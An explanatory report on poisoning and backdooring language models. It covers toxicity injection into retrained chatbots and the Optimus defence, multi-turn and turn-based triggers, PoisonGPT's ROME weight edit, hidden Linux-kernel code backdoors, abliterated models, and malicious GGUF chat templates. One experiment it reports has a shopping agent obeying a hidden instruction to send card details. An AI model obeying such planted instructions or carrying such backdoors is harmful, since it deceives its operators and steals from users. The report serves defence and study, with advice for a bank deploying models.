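If a chatbot learns from its conversations, any user can add to its training data. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, was designed to learn this way. Malicious users taught it racist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021, *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*).

The incident left little technical information about how the training had gone wrong. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) therefore studied the problem in chatbots that developers retrain periodically on recent conversations. The developers train the chatbot to imitate the human side of each conversation, because training on its own replies could reinforce its mistakes. An attacker posing as a user thus writes some of the replies that the next version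 will learn to give, but cannot control other people's conversations or the training program.

Weeks and colleagues automated the attack by using language models to play the malicious users. In one version, the attacker tried to make the chatbot abusive in general. In the other, the attacker planted a Trojan that triggered abuse only when a message contained a chosen phrase. Abusive replies that suited the conversation worked better than ones picked at random from an existing collection, and chatbots trained to show traits such as empathy were harder to corrupt.

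In *Optimus* (2026), Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues later repeated both attacks on a small chatbot. After the Trojan attack, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 62 per cent of inputs containing the trigger phrase but only about 1 per cent of harmless inputs without it. After the general attack, it gave toxic replies to 14 per cent of harmless inputs and 55 per cent of toxic ones.

Large commercial models can have a similar weakness. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned models on examples people had submitted through its website.

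### Optimus and the limits of filtering

One defence is to use a classifier to remove toxic examples before training, but Weeks and colleagues found that attackers could get past such filters by altering the wording with ready-made tools. Virginia Tech (2023), describing co-author Bimal Viswanath's work on this problem, also warned that an attacker can respond to a filter built for one kind of toxic language by changing the language.

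Cheruvu and colleagues designed the defence Optimus to work even when the classifier misses many toxic replies. Optimus first asks a language model trained to refuse harmful requests whether it would be safe to continue a conversation, and treats "no" as a sign of toxicity. It then replaces each flagged reply with a harmless one, either a stock sentence or a reply written for that conversation. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.

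In a last step, the chatbot trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation, one harmless and one toxic. The method, Direct Preference Optimization, tries to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{h}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{h}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{t}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{t}\mid x)}\right)$$

*x* is the conversation so far, and *y*ₕ and *y*ₜ are the harmless and the toxic reply. π is the probability that the chatbot gives a particular reply, and π₀ is the same probability in a copy frozen before this step. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the chatbot must match the frozen copy. The quantity rises when the harmless reply becomes more likely and the toxic one less likely. Cheruvu and colleagues expect this to teach the chatbot a general preference that also covers toxic examples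 the classifier missed.

The tests of Optimus used a chatbot built from LLaMA-2-Chat, with both openly offensive replies and "specialised" ones that are harder to recognise, such as agreeing with a toxic remark or ignoring a user's distress. The table gives the percentage of toxic inputs that drew a toxic reply. The rows for the full defence use replies written for each conversation.

| Training | Offensive | Specialised |
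|---|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Filter only, Optimus classifier | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Filter only, OpenAI's moderation service | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Full Optimus, own classifier | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Full Optimus, OpenAI's moderation service | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Filtering alone left both chatbots far more toxic than one trained on clean data. The full defence did much better, but fine-tuning took about twice as much computing time. In the repeat of the Weeks attacks, it cut toxic replies to the trigger phrase from 62 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

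All the percentages in the table may be too low, because the program that judged the replies caught only about 60 per cent of toxic ones. Cheruvu and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that Optimus can tolerate extreme bias in the classifier. When they made the classifier miss 85 per cent of the examples in which a reply agreed with a toxic remark, the chatbot gave toxic replies 46 per cent of the time, which is better than with no defence but far worse than with clean training.

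Optimus wouldn't help the bank with Harrow Recovery, because a complaint about a stolen card is polite and the harm is in its label. The defence also assumes that the base model and training code are trustworthy.

### Triggers spread over several turns

Research on Trojans in language models first focused on single messages. In 2024, several groups studied whole conversations, among them Chen, Ivanov and colleagues in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes an attack triggered by topics, such as robbery or drugs, placed in different rounds of a conversation.

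*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) confirmed that a model can learn to react only when all the triggers have appeared. This makes testing much harder, because a tester can try 1,000 suspicious phrases one by one in 1,000 conversations but needs about a million to try every ordered pair. The paper also proposed a defence that runs while the model writes its answer. This defence reduced the Trojan's success rate to as little as 0.35 per cent.

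A trigger can be a point in the conversation rather than particular words. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the Trojan becomes active at a chosen turn, when the bot might start to insert advertisements or give worse answers. An auditor who always stops after three turns would miss a Trojan set for the sixth. The attacker plants the Trojan by compromising the code that calculates the loss during training. This leaves the stored dataset unchanged, so someone could read every example and find nothing wrong. A trigger can also come from the bot's answers instead of the user's messages, as in the attacks covered by *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026).

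### What the bank can catch by reading

Anyone who can write to the bank's project folder can change the bot's example messages. This may include developers, a contractor hired to write examples, and a thief with a developer's password. Customers can't write to the folder, so their messages reach the next training run only if an employee or a script copies them into the file.

Suppose an employee reviews the conversations that the bot handled badly each week and adds some of the messages as new training examples. The fraudster can then write some of those messages by sending complaints about Harrow Recovery, but the employee still chooses the labels. If the employee correctly chooses `report_lost_card`, the complaints do no harm. The Trojan works only if they are labelled `check_balance`, which could happen if the employee is careless or if a script saves time by accepting the bot's own guess.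 Automatic labelling would let outsiders influence both the message and its label.

The 250-document figure comes from language models that write text, while the bank's DIET model is a small classifier, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many mislabelled complaints the fraudster would need. Weeks and colleagues found it harder to plant a reliable Trojan in a chatbot that writes its own replies than in a classifier, so the bank should assume that far fewer than 250 complaints could work.

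The bank's file is small enough to check by hand. If it holds 2,000 messages and 20 are false, a colleague can read every line in a day or two, and would probably notice the same unfamiliar company appearing repeatedly under the wrong label. After that, the colleague only has to check the lines that have changed since the last approved version. The person who checks the lines should not be the person who added them.

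Trying to find poisoned documents by reading a large language model's training text is hopeless. If the documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had roughly a one per cent chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic searches can cover far more, but someone has to specify roughly what to look for. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a planted response to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

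It helps to record where each example came from. Chkroun and Azaria built a chatbot called Safebot, which learns replies from its users and stores each one with the name of the user who taught it. When other users report a reply as offensive, Safebot can find who taught it, and it removes everything learned from repeat offenders. It also has to guard against users who falsely report good replies. Chkroun and Azaria considered it impractical to check every new reply by hand for a chatbot open to the public. But a bank with a few dozen new examples a week can record the source of each one and also check it by hand.

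Safebot looks up its replies in a list, so deleting a reply from the list removes it. But a model that has already learned from a line in the bank's training file doesn't change when that line is deleted, so the bank would have to retrain the model from scratch.

Somebody who has the trained archive but not the example messages can do none of this. The word "Harrow" might still be in the vocabulary, but nothing there would connect it with a wrong label. Testing the bot's general performance is unlikely to help either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. Even somebody with the complete set of examples couldn't use it to detect a change made to the finished weights, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration.

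Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first and the defender can examine the data and the model afterwards. Only a defender who holds the data has this advantage. A bank that downloads base weights for a newer bot usually can't see the text they were trained on, so the only training data it can examine is its own fine-tuning examples. It should at least keep those and record which version of them produced each model. If a customer reports that the bot mishandles complaints about Harrow Recovery, the staff can search the right file for the name, remove the false lines and train a replacement.

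## PoisonGPT: an edited model under a borrowed name

Poisoning works through the training data, but anyone with a copy of a finished model can also change its weights directly. In July 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it would state one falsehood. The company then published the model under a name one letter short of the real publisher's.

### The demonstration

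GPT-J-6B is a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a research group that lets anyone download its models. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin downloaded it from Hugging Face and edited it to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it to a new Hugging Face account called "EleuterAI", without the "h" of the real name. In their scenario, a school builds a history tutor on the edited model and its students learn the false fact.

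To see whether a hosting site could catch such an edit by testing, they ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic statements. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent, so a pass mark would probably not have separated them. ToxiGen was the only benchmark they reported, and it does not test knowledge of space travel.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The fake page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. The demonstration is therefore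 good evidence that an edited model can be published, but it provides almost no evidence that the name fooled anyone.

Mithril also had a commercial interest, as it was about to launch a tool for proving which data and code had produced a model. A Hugging Face spokeswoman called the company's framing an advertisement but agreed that the available ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

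### How ROME rewrites a fact

Mithril made the edit with rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They ran the model normally and recorded its internal values, then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal value from the normal run to see how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

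The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single value in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, a small network that processes each token separately.

A feed-forward network works in two steps. The first turns the token's numbers into a longer list, and the second multiplies this list by a matrix of weights. Meng and colleagues treat the second step as a store of facts. The list is a key, which identifies the subject, and the result of the multiplication is a value, which holds what the model has learned about that subject. To change a fact, ROME changes the matrix so that one key returns a new value:

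$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

- *W* is the original matrix and *Ŵ* the edited one.
- *k*\* is the key for the chosen subject, here "first man who landed on the moon".
- *v*\* is the new value, which leads the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin".
- *Wk*\* is the value that the original matrix returns for that key, so *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the change the editor needs.
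- *C* equals *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys. It records which patterns are common among keys, as estimated from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- *Λ* is the needed change divided by a single number, so that the new value comes out at the right size.
- The superscript *T* turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.

Multiplying the column *Λ* by a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row of the matrix is a multiple of that one row. Including *C* directs the change away from patterns that many other keys share, which limits the damage to other facts.

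A small example shows how an edit can also change what the model returns for similar subjects. Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers, that *W* returns every key unchanged, and that *C* also leaves keys unchanged and so drops out of the formula. The subject's key is (1, 0), and the attacker wants it to return (0, 1). *Λ* is then (−1, 1), and *Ŵ* has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But a third key, (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the subject's, now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

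To find the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name preceded by various short random texts and averages the results. It finds the value by searching for numbers that make the model give the new answer without changing how it generally describes the subject. Only the final step alters the model's weights, and it changes just one matrix in one layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. The false answer became more likely than the true one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent when they rephrased the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the original answer was still correct. The unedited model preferred that answer 83.0 per cent of the time and the edited models 78.9 per cent. Huynh and Hardouin therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that an edited model is accurate on every prompt except the target.

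The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle." A model that names Gagarin as the first man on the moon might therefore still answer correctly when asked what Neil Armstrong is famous for, and a tester who asked only that question would then miss the edit.

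### Why benchmarks barely register the change

An edit that changes the answer to one question in a 1,000-question benchmark moves the score by 0.1 percentage points. Usually the changed fact isn't in the benchmark. Side effects are also easy to miss, because they tend to affect facts close to the edited one, while most benchmarks cover a wide range of subjects.

Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL show how much the choice of questions matters. They compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact. They measured damage by the model's accuracy on unrelated facts and by how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects.

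| Model | Unrelated facts (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned on one fact | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Edited with ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

Even the badly damaged fine-tuned model performed almost normally on unrelated facts. Edits to newer models also barely change test scores. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that inserting misinformation into Llama3-8B-Instruct with ROME lowered its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 62.2 to 61.1, while its score on a reasoning test stayed at 99.6.

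A bank that builds its newer bot on a downloaded model would do better to write its own test. It could ask the model for the lost-card number, the fees and the names of the bank's regulators, each in several wordings, and compare the answers with the correct ones. Such a test takes little work and would catch an edit to any fact it covers, but not to one that nobody at the bank thought to include.

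### Side effects and traces of an edit

Some edits damage the model far more than an attacker would want. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied single ROME edits to fresh copies of GPT-J and measured each copy's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. A few edits made the perplexity extremely high. After one of them, which added the true fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could write only meaningless text.

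A common check for side effects, which tests whether the model still recalls unrelated facts, can miss even this kind of collapse. An edit to GPT-2 XL about an Apple product received a perfect score on that check, but the model's performance on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell nearly to the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues recommend using perplexity to detect collapse quickly because it rose sharply in the collapsed models.

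The alarm is less useful against a careful attacker, who can also measure perplexity and discard any copy that fails. ROME has also improved. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the collapses partly to ROME's official code, which computed the key in two inconsistent ways, and proposed a correction. A revised version, r-ROME, also addressed the problem. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that performance still declined after many edits, but a PoisonGPT-style attack needs only one edit.

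ROME edits also leave traces in the weights, because they make the new answer unusually prominent in the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on 600 edited matrices to identify the inserted answer. On GPT-J it was right for 97.6 per cent of ROME edits, without access to the original weights or the question whose answer had been changed. If it returned "Yuri Gagarin", an investigator would know which questions to ask the model.

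Youssef and colleagues could also undo many edits. They split the edited matrix into components, ordered by size, and removed the largest ones, where the edit was concentrated. This restored the original answer in up to 80 per cent of cases for GPT-J and up to 63 per cent for the newer Qwen2.5. The main experiments assume that the defender knows which matrix to examine and that the attacker used a known kind of editing. *Position* (2025) warns that some other editing methods remain hard to detect, especially when the edited facts differ from those used to train the detector.

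Attackers can now insert actions as well as facts into a model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (November 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that does this without retraining. Microsoft's researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that a trigger, such as a change of date, made the model issue an attacker's command. When the researchers asked AI systems to audit the weights, the systems could spot unusual changes, but reliable detection required the original weights for comparison. Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use the technique.

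### Checking the weights and checking the name

PoisonGPT combined altered weights with a false identity. Either can occur without the other, as the table shows for four possible downloads of GPT-J.

| Download | Original weights? | Genuine publisher name? |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's own copy | Yes | Yes |
| The edited model from "EleuterAI" | No | No |
| The edited model from Mithril's own account | No | Yes |
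| An exact copy from "EleuterAI" | Yes | No |

Comparing hashes reveals that the weights in both edited copies were altered, provided that the original model's hash comes from EleutherAI and not from the fake page. This check takes seconds and works whatever the attacker changed, which makes it much stronger than a benchmark. It can't show whether the change is harmful.

Users can guard against the false name by checking the publisher. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account, so a user who copies the exact account name from EleutherAI's website avoids the fake. A digital signature can also confirm the publisher, but it would not have exposed the edit in the copy on Mithril's account, because Mithril could have signed the edited model under its own name.

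The exact copy under the false name would pass every test, but whoever controls the account could replace its weights after the bank had approved the source. The bank should therefore record the approved file's hash as well as the account name, and have its download program refuse any file that doesn't match both.

### Five models that add a line to Linux code

By 2026, attackers could give a model a hidden behaviour that covered a whole class of requests. Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE demonstrated this in July in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, using five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Each model repairs security flaws in ordinary code correctly. When the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model still repairs the flaw but adds a line that writes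 "Hacked" to the system's log. The line is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker might insert.

Mada fine-tuned one adapter for each model, usually with 2,500 examples. The extra line appeared in 802 of them, all presented as Linux kernel files. Another 787 had the same kinds of flaw in other C programs and operating systems, without the extra line, so that the models wouldn't learn to add it to all C code. The remaining examples covered other programming languages and real repairs. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

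He then gave every model the same 941 test prompts. The extra line appeared in every answer to the 613 Linux prompts and in no answer to the other 328. The models still repaired the flaw every time, so a reviewer who checked only the repair would have approved the code.

These results are striking, but they come from a company that sells protection against such models, and the tests were narrow. Mada set aside 463 Linux prompts to test whether the behaviour carried over to unfamiliar files, but the prompts came from only four files. All the Linux training examples also included real kernel file paths, so the models may have learned to recognise the paths more than the code, and the reported tests don't separate the two. There were no false alarms in 328 prompts, but the true rate could still be close to one per cent.

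The attack is still practical, since a path works well as a trigger. In a separate experiment, Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model write code that attackers could exploit. The experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

The equivalent trigger in the bank's language-model bot would be a subject. For example, a Trojan could activate whenever a customer complained about a stolen card, however they worded it. A search for suspicious phrases would miss it, but a tester who asked about stolen cards would activate it at once. Mada therefore recommends testing a model in the situations an attacker would most want to target. He also recommends examining the model's internal values while it runs, but his published results don't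 include a test of that approach.

### When the weights are supposed to differ

Comparing a model with the original helps much less when users want a modified one. Many people download "abliterated" models, which somebody has stripped of the ability to refuse requests by finding the pattern of internal values associated with refusal and subtracting it from the weights. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, and that most come from individuals.

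In October 2026, Schneier (2026) quoted a warning about these models in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*. The warning comes from *How Abliterated Models Can Get You Pwned*, a report by the security company ProjectDiscovery. ProjectDiscovery argues that any model with edited weights can carry a Trojan, including ordinary fine-tuned versions, and that the trigger could be a customer's name or a future date.

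Some accounts of the story give a cost of under $50. That figure appears in slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a developer's post about ProjectDiscovery's work. According to the post, ProjectDiscovery put a Trojan into a model with 7 billion parameters and ran it in a coding assistant. The assistant handled every normal request properly but stole credentials when it received the trigger phrase. The cost is plausible, given that AISLE reports spending about $30.

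Comparing an abliterated model's hash with the original's can't show whether it has a Trojan, because abliteration itself changes the hash. Comparing the weights can still help. Help Net Security reports that, according to Microsoft, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implants like those in Lazarus make large changes in a few places. But this comparison wouldn't identify a Trojan added by fine-tuning, as AISLE's was.

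Users also can't rely on switching off a Trojan they haven't found. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress Trojans in 16 models by pushing the models' internal values in a chosen direction as they ran. A direction based on general questions about hidden intentions worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. The practical course for the bank is to get the original model from its publisher and do any fine-tuning itself, so that it knows which changes to expect.

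### False names without altered weights

Two other cases from 2026 relied on a false identity but not on altered weights. In May, a fake repository posed as the source of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its download count was probably inflated and is therefore poor evidence of how many people the fake reached. An inflated count can also make a fake more convincing, because many users take popularity as a sign that others have already checked a model.

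In November, the software security company JFrog reported fake models that stole credentials. A thief who wants passwords or cloud keys doesn't need to change how a model answers. Someone only has to trust the name and run what comes with the download. Testing the model's answers would miss such an attack, and so would even a perfect method of finding Trojans in weights.

The bank therefore has to check everything it downloads with a model, including any code and the installation instructions. A safe format such as safetensors doesn't protect an employee who follows an instruction to run a separate program, and a malicious chat template can change a bot's behaviour even if the weights are genuine. The bank can reduce the risk by having one trusted employee confirm the publisher's account, download the files to an isolated computer that holds no passwords or keys, and copy only the approved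 files to the bank's own storage. Other staff and the bot's servers would then get the model from that storage, so nobody else would have to notice a missing letter in the publisher's name.

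## Malware and hidden instructions in GGUF files, November 2026

Developers who run a language model on their own computers often download it as a GGUF file, which combines the weights, the settings and the chat template. An attacker can add malware or hidden instructions to such a file without changing the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan on 26 November of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

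### Five repositories from two accounts

Düzgün is a security researcher who publishes under the name Malspark. The five repositories came from two accounts that used different methods. The download figures are from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

| Account | Repositories | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Malware at the end of the model file, and a template that makes the model print a command to start it |
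| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells an AI agent to download and run a script |

The malware in the Mir2k files is a Windows program called ollie. It steals passwords saved in browsers, records keystrokes and webcam pictures, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Security companies call such a program a remote access trojan, which is different from a hidden behaviour in a model.

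Nobody knows how many computers were infected. Hugging Face counts downloads, not the victims mentioned in Düzgün's title, and one person can download a model several times. Loading a Mir2k file or chatting with the model was not enough to infect a computer, because the user also had to run the printed command. The timdedid template could do harm only if an agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the template's instructions.

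The count also kept rising after the report. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a total of 2,807 on 28 November, from a checker he doesn't name. Someone can also inflate a count, as probably happened in May with the fake Privacy Filter repository. It showed over 244,000 downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

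The German news site KIberblick independently checked part of the story. Its article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Faisal says it did so because they breached its content policy. But Ollama, a program for running models locally with its own online library, still offered a copy of a timdedid model, with 173 downloads. The hash that Ollama listed for this copy matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, which confirms that the file was still on offer. KIberblick didn't download or analyse it, so the account of what the files do depends on Düzgün's work.

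### Four parts and a space after them

A GGUF file has four parts, in this order:

- The header identifies the format and gives the number of metadata entries and tensors. Tensors are the arrays of numbers that make up the weights.
- The metadata holds the settings of the model and its tokenizer, and usually the chat template.
- The tensor table gives the shape, number type and position of each tensor.
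- The weights come last, after some padding.

Most GGUF files contain quantized weights, which are rounded to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies behind open models usually publish only the full-precision weights, and that volunteers make most of the GGUF versions. A bank that downloads a GGUF file therefore often has to trust a stranger as well as the company that trained the model.

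Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the parts of the file that the header and table point to, and ignore anything after the last tensor. The size of this ignored part is easy to calculate:

$$\text{surplus} = F - \left(D + \max_i\,(o_i + s_i)\right)$$

*F* is the size of the file and *D* is the position where the weights begin. For each tensor *i*, *o*ᵢ is the distance from *D* to its start and *s*ᵢ is its size, so the expression in the large brackets is the end of the farthest tensor. Suppose the weights begin at byte 10,000 and the farthest tensor starts 4,000,000 bytes later and is 500,000 bytes long. The model then ends at byte 4,510,000. If the file has 15,980,000 bytes, the last 11,470,000 are not part of the model.

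That is about the size of ollie, the malware that the Mir2k files carried in this space. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the malware, and the other held the malware in compressed form. A scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes, or looks for the usual marks of a Windows program, could miss it, but the subtraction reveals it in both files. Safetensors files don't have this weakness, because their loader rejects any file that the tensors don't fill exactly.

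### Instructions the user never sees

The chat template assembles the text that the model reads before each reply. It marks who wrote what and normally puts the operator's instructions at the start. Developers usually write templates in Jinja2, a language that allows conditions and loops, so a template can check what a user has written and insert more text that the model reads but the chat window doesn't show.

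Suppose the bank's newer bot runs on a GGUF file with the original model's weights but an altered template. A customer writes "I can't find my card". The template finds the word "card" and adds an instruction to give a fraudster's telephone number. The model is likely to follow this instruction as if it came from the bank. The customer sees a polite reply with the fraudster's number.

Fogel and colleagues describe the altered template like this:

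$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi,\ T(m)) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *m* is the conversation, *m*ᵤ is the user's latest message, *T* is the original template and *T′* is the altered one. The trigger is *τ*, and *π* is the hidden instruction, which *T′* places before everything else. In the second line, the trigger is absent and both templates produce exactly the same text, so ordinary testing of the model's answers doesn't reveal the alteration.

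The trigger in the timdedid files was "What is", a phrase that almost any user would eventually type. The Mir2k template had no trigger and added its instruction to every conversation.

Changing the template changes the hash of a GGUF file, but not the hash of a safetensors weights file, which usually comes with the template in a separate file.

Restricting what a template can do on the computer doesn't solve the problem either. In 2024, developers fixed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that had let templates run an attacker's code. The fix doesn't affect hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text.

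### Eighteen models and four engines

Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that a template could carry hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar and Fujitsu, then measured how reliably models follow them. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger.

In the first test, the models answered 500 factual questions under each of these four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. In the second test, a request for references triggered an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The address was either visible, hidden in a comment that a web page wouldn't display, or encoded. The table gives the averages for all 18 models.

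| Measure | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Visible address included | 0% | about 90% |
| Hidden address included | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded address included | 0% | 67% |

With only the trigger or only the altered template, the models answered about as accurately as before and never included the address.

The averages cover large differences between models. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97.2 per cent correct answers to 0.2 per cent, while Qwen3-4B still got 67.6 per cent right. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully also tend to obey hidden ones, but don't claim to have shown a causal link. If the pattern holds, a bank that replaces its model with a more capable one could make a malicious template more dangerous.

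The researchers repeated both tests with only three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger, the models answered between 2 and 10 per cent of questions correctly on every engine. Changing the engine therefore does not prevent the attack, because every engine runs the template before the model reads anything.

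The attack worked less consistently on agents, which can use tools as well as write text. The researchers ran three models on two public test collections and counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. Mistral-8B did so in 61 per cent of cases in one collection and 83 per cent in the other. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction, but often overlooked it while reasoning about the user's task or ran out of space before acting.

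Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the attack bypassed every defence against injected instructions that they tested. One defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, though it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

The most worrying demonstration for a bank involved a shopping agent. When a checkout form appeared, the template inserted an instruction to send the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker before completing the purchase. The agent sent the details in all four trials that reached the checkout and sent nothing in the three that did not. The shop was a mock-up and the card details were invented. Seven trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can steal data while finishing its task normally.

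Templates can also affect a bot that only sorts messages. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that puts a hidden instruction into the template of a chat model used for classification. If the bank used such a model to assign intents, an attacker could add one sentence to the template and send complaints about Harrow Recovery to `check_balance`, without poisoning any training examples.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning, and then removed them. They had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system but that it would consider the issue in future. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Hugging Face acted faster in November 2026 and disabled five known repositories, but this doesn't protect users from new malicious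 templates.

### Malware first, instructions later

The Mir2k models appeared on 22 and 24 November. Their files already contained ollie, but their templates were clean. On 26 November, whoever controlled the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The models began to print the command only after this. Whoever controlled the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, and could have filled them later.

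A bank that tested one of these models on 25 November would have seen normal answers and found nothing wrong in the template, although a check for surplus bytes would have found the malware. An attack like timdedid's needs only a template, so if the attacker waited in the same way, there would be nothing in the file to find before the change.

A scan therefore covers only one version of a file, and approval shouldn't carry over to the next. If the bank's server fetched the newest version automatically, it would have replaced the approved file on 26 November with one nobody had checked. KIberblick recommends recording the exact revision as well as the hash, and checking every new version. People who downloaded a Mir2k file before the change should still remove it, because it contains the malware even though it never prints the command.

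Düzgün's own scan has the same limitation, since a repository that was clean on 26 November could have changed the next day. The count of five also isn't an estimate of all the malicious models on Hugging Face, because the scan examined templates and file structure and couldn't detect behaviour trained into the weights.

### Data hidden inside the weights

Attackers can also hide malware in the weights. Düzgün traces this idea to *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper in which researchers wrote malware into the low-order bits of a model's weights. These bits affect a number's value least, like the last digits of a long decimal. Changing the last eight bits of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 moves it by at most 0.000015, so the model's answers would hardly change.

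At one bit per weight, hiding a file the size of ollie would take about 11.5 million weights, less than one per cent of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of the timdedid models. Quantized files offer less room, because a four-bit weight has only 16 possible values and changing even its last bit makes a noticeable difference.

Data hidden this way does nothing by itself, because the loading program uses the altered bits as parts of numbers in multiplications and never runs them as instructions. A second program has to collect the right bits, put them together in the right order and start the result. The malware at the end of the Mir2k files also did nothing until somebody ran the printed command.

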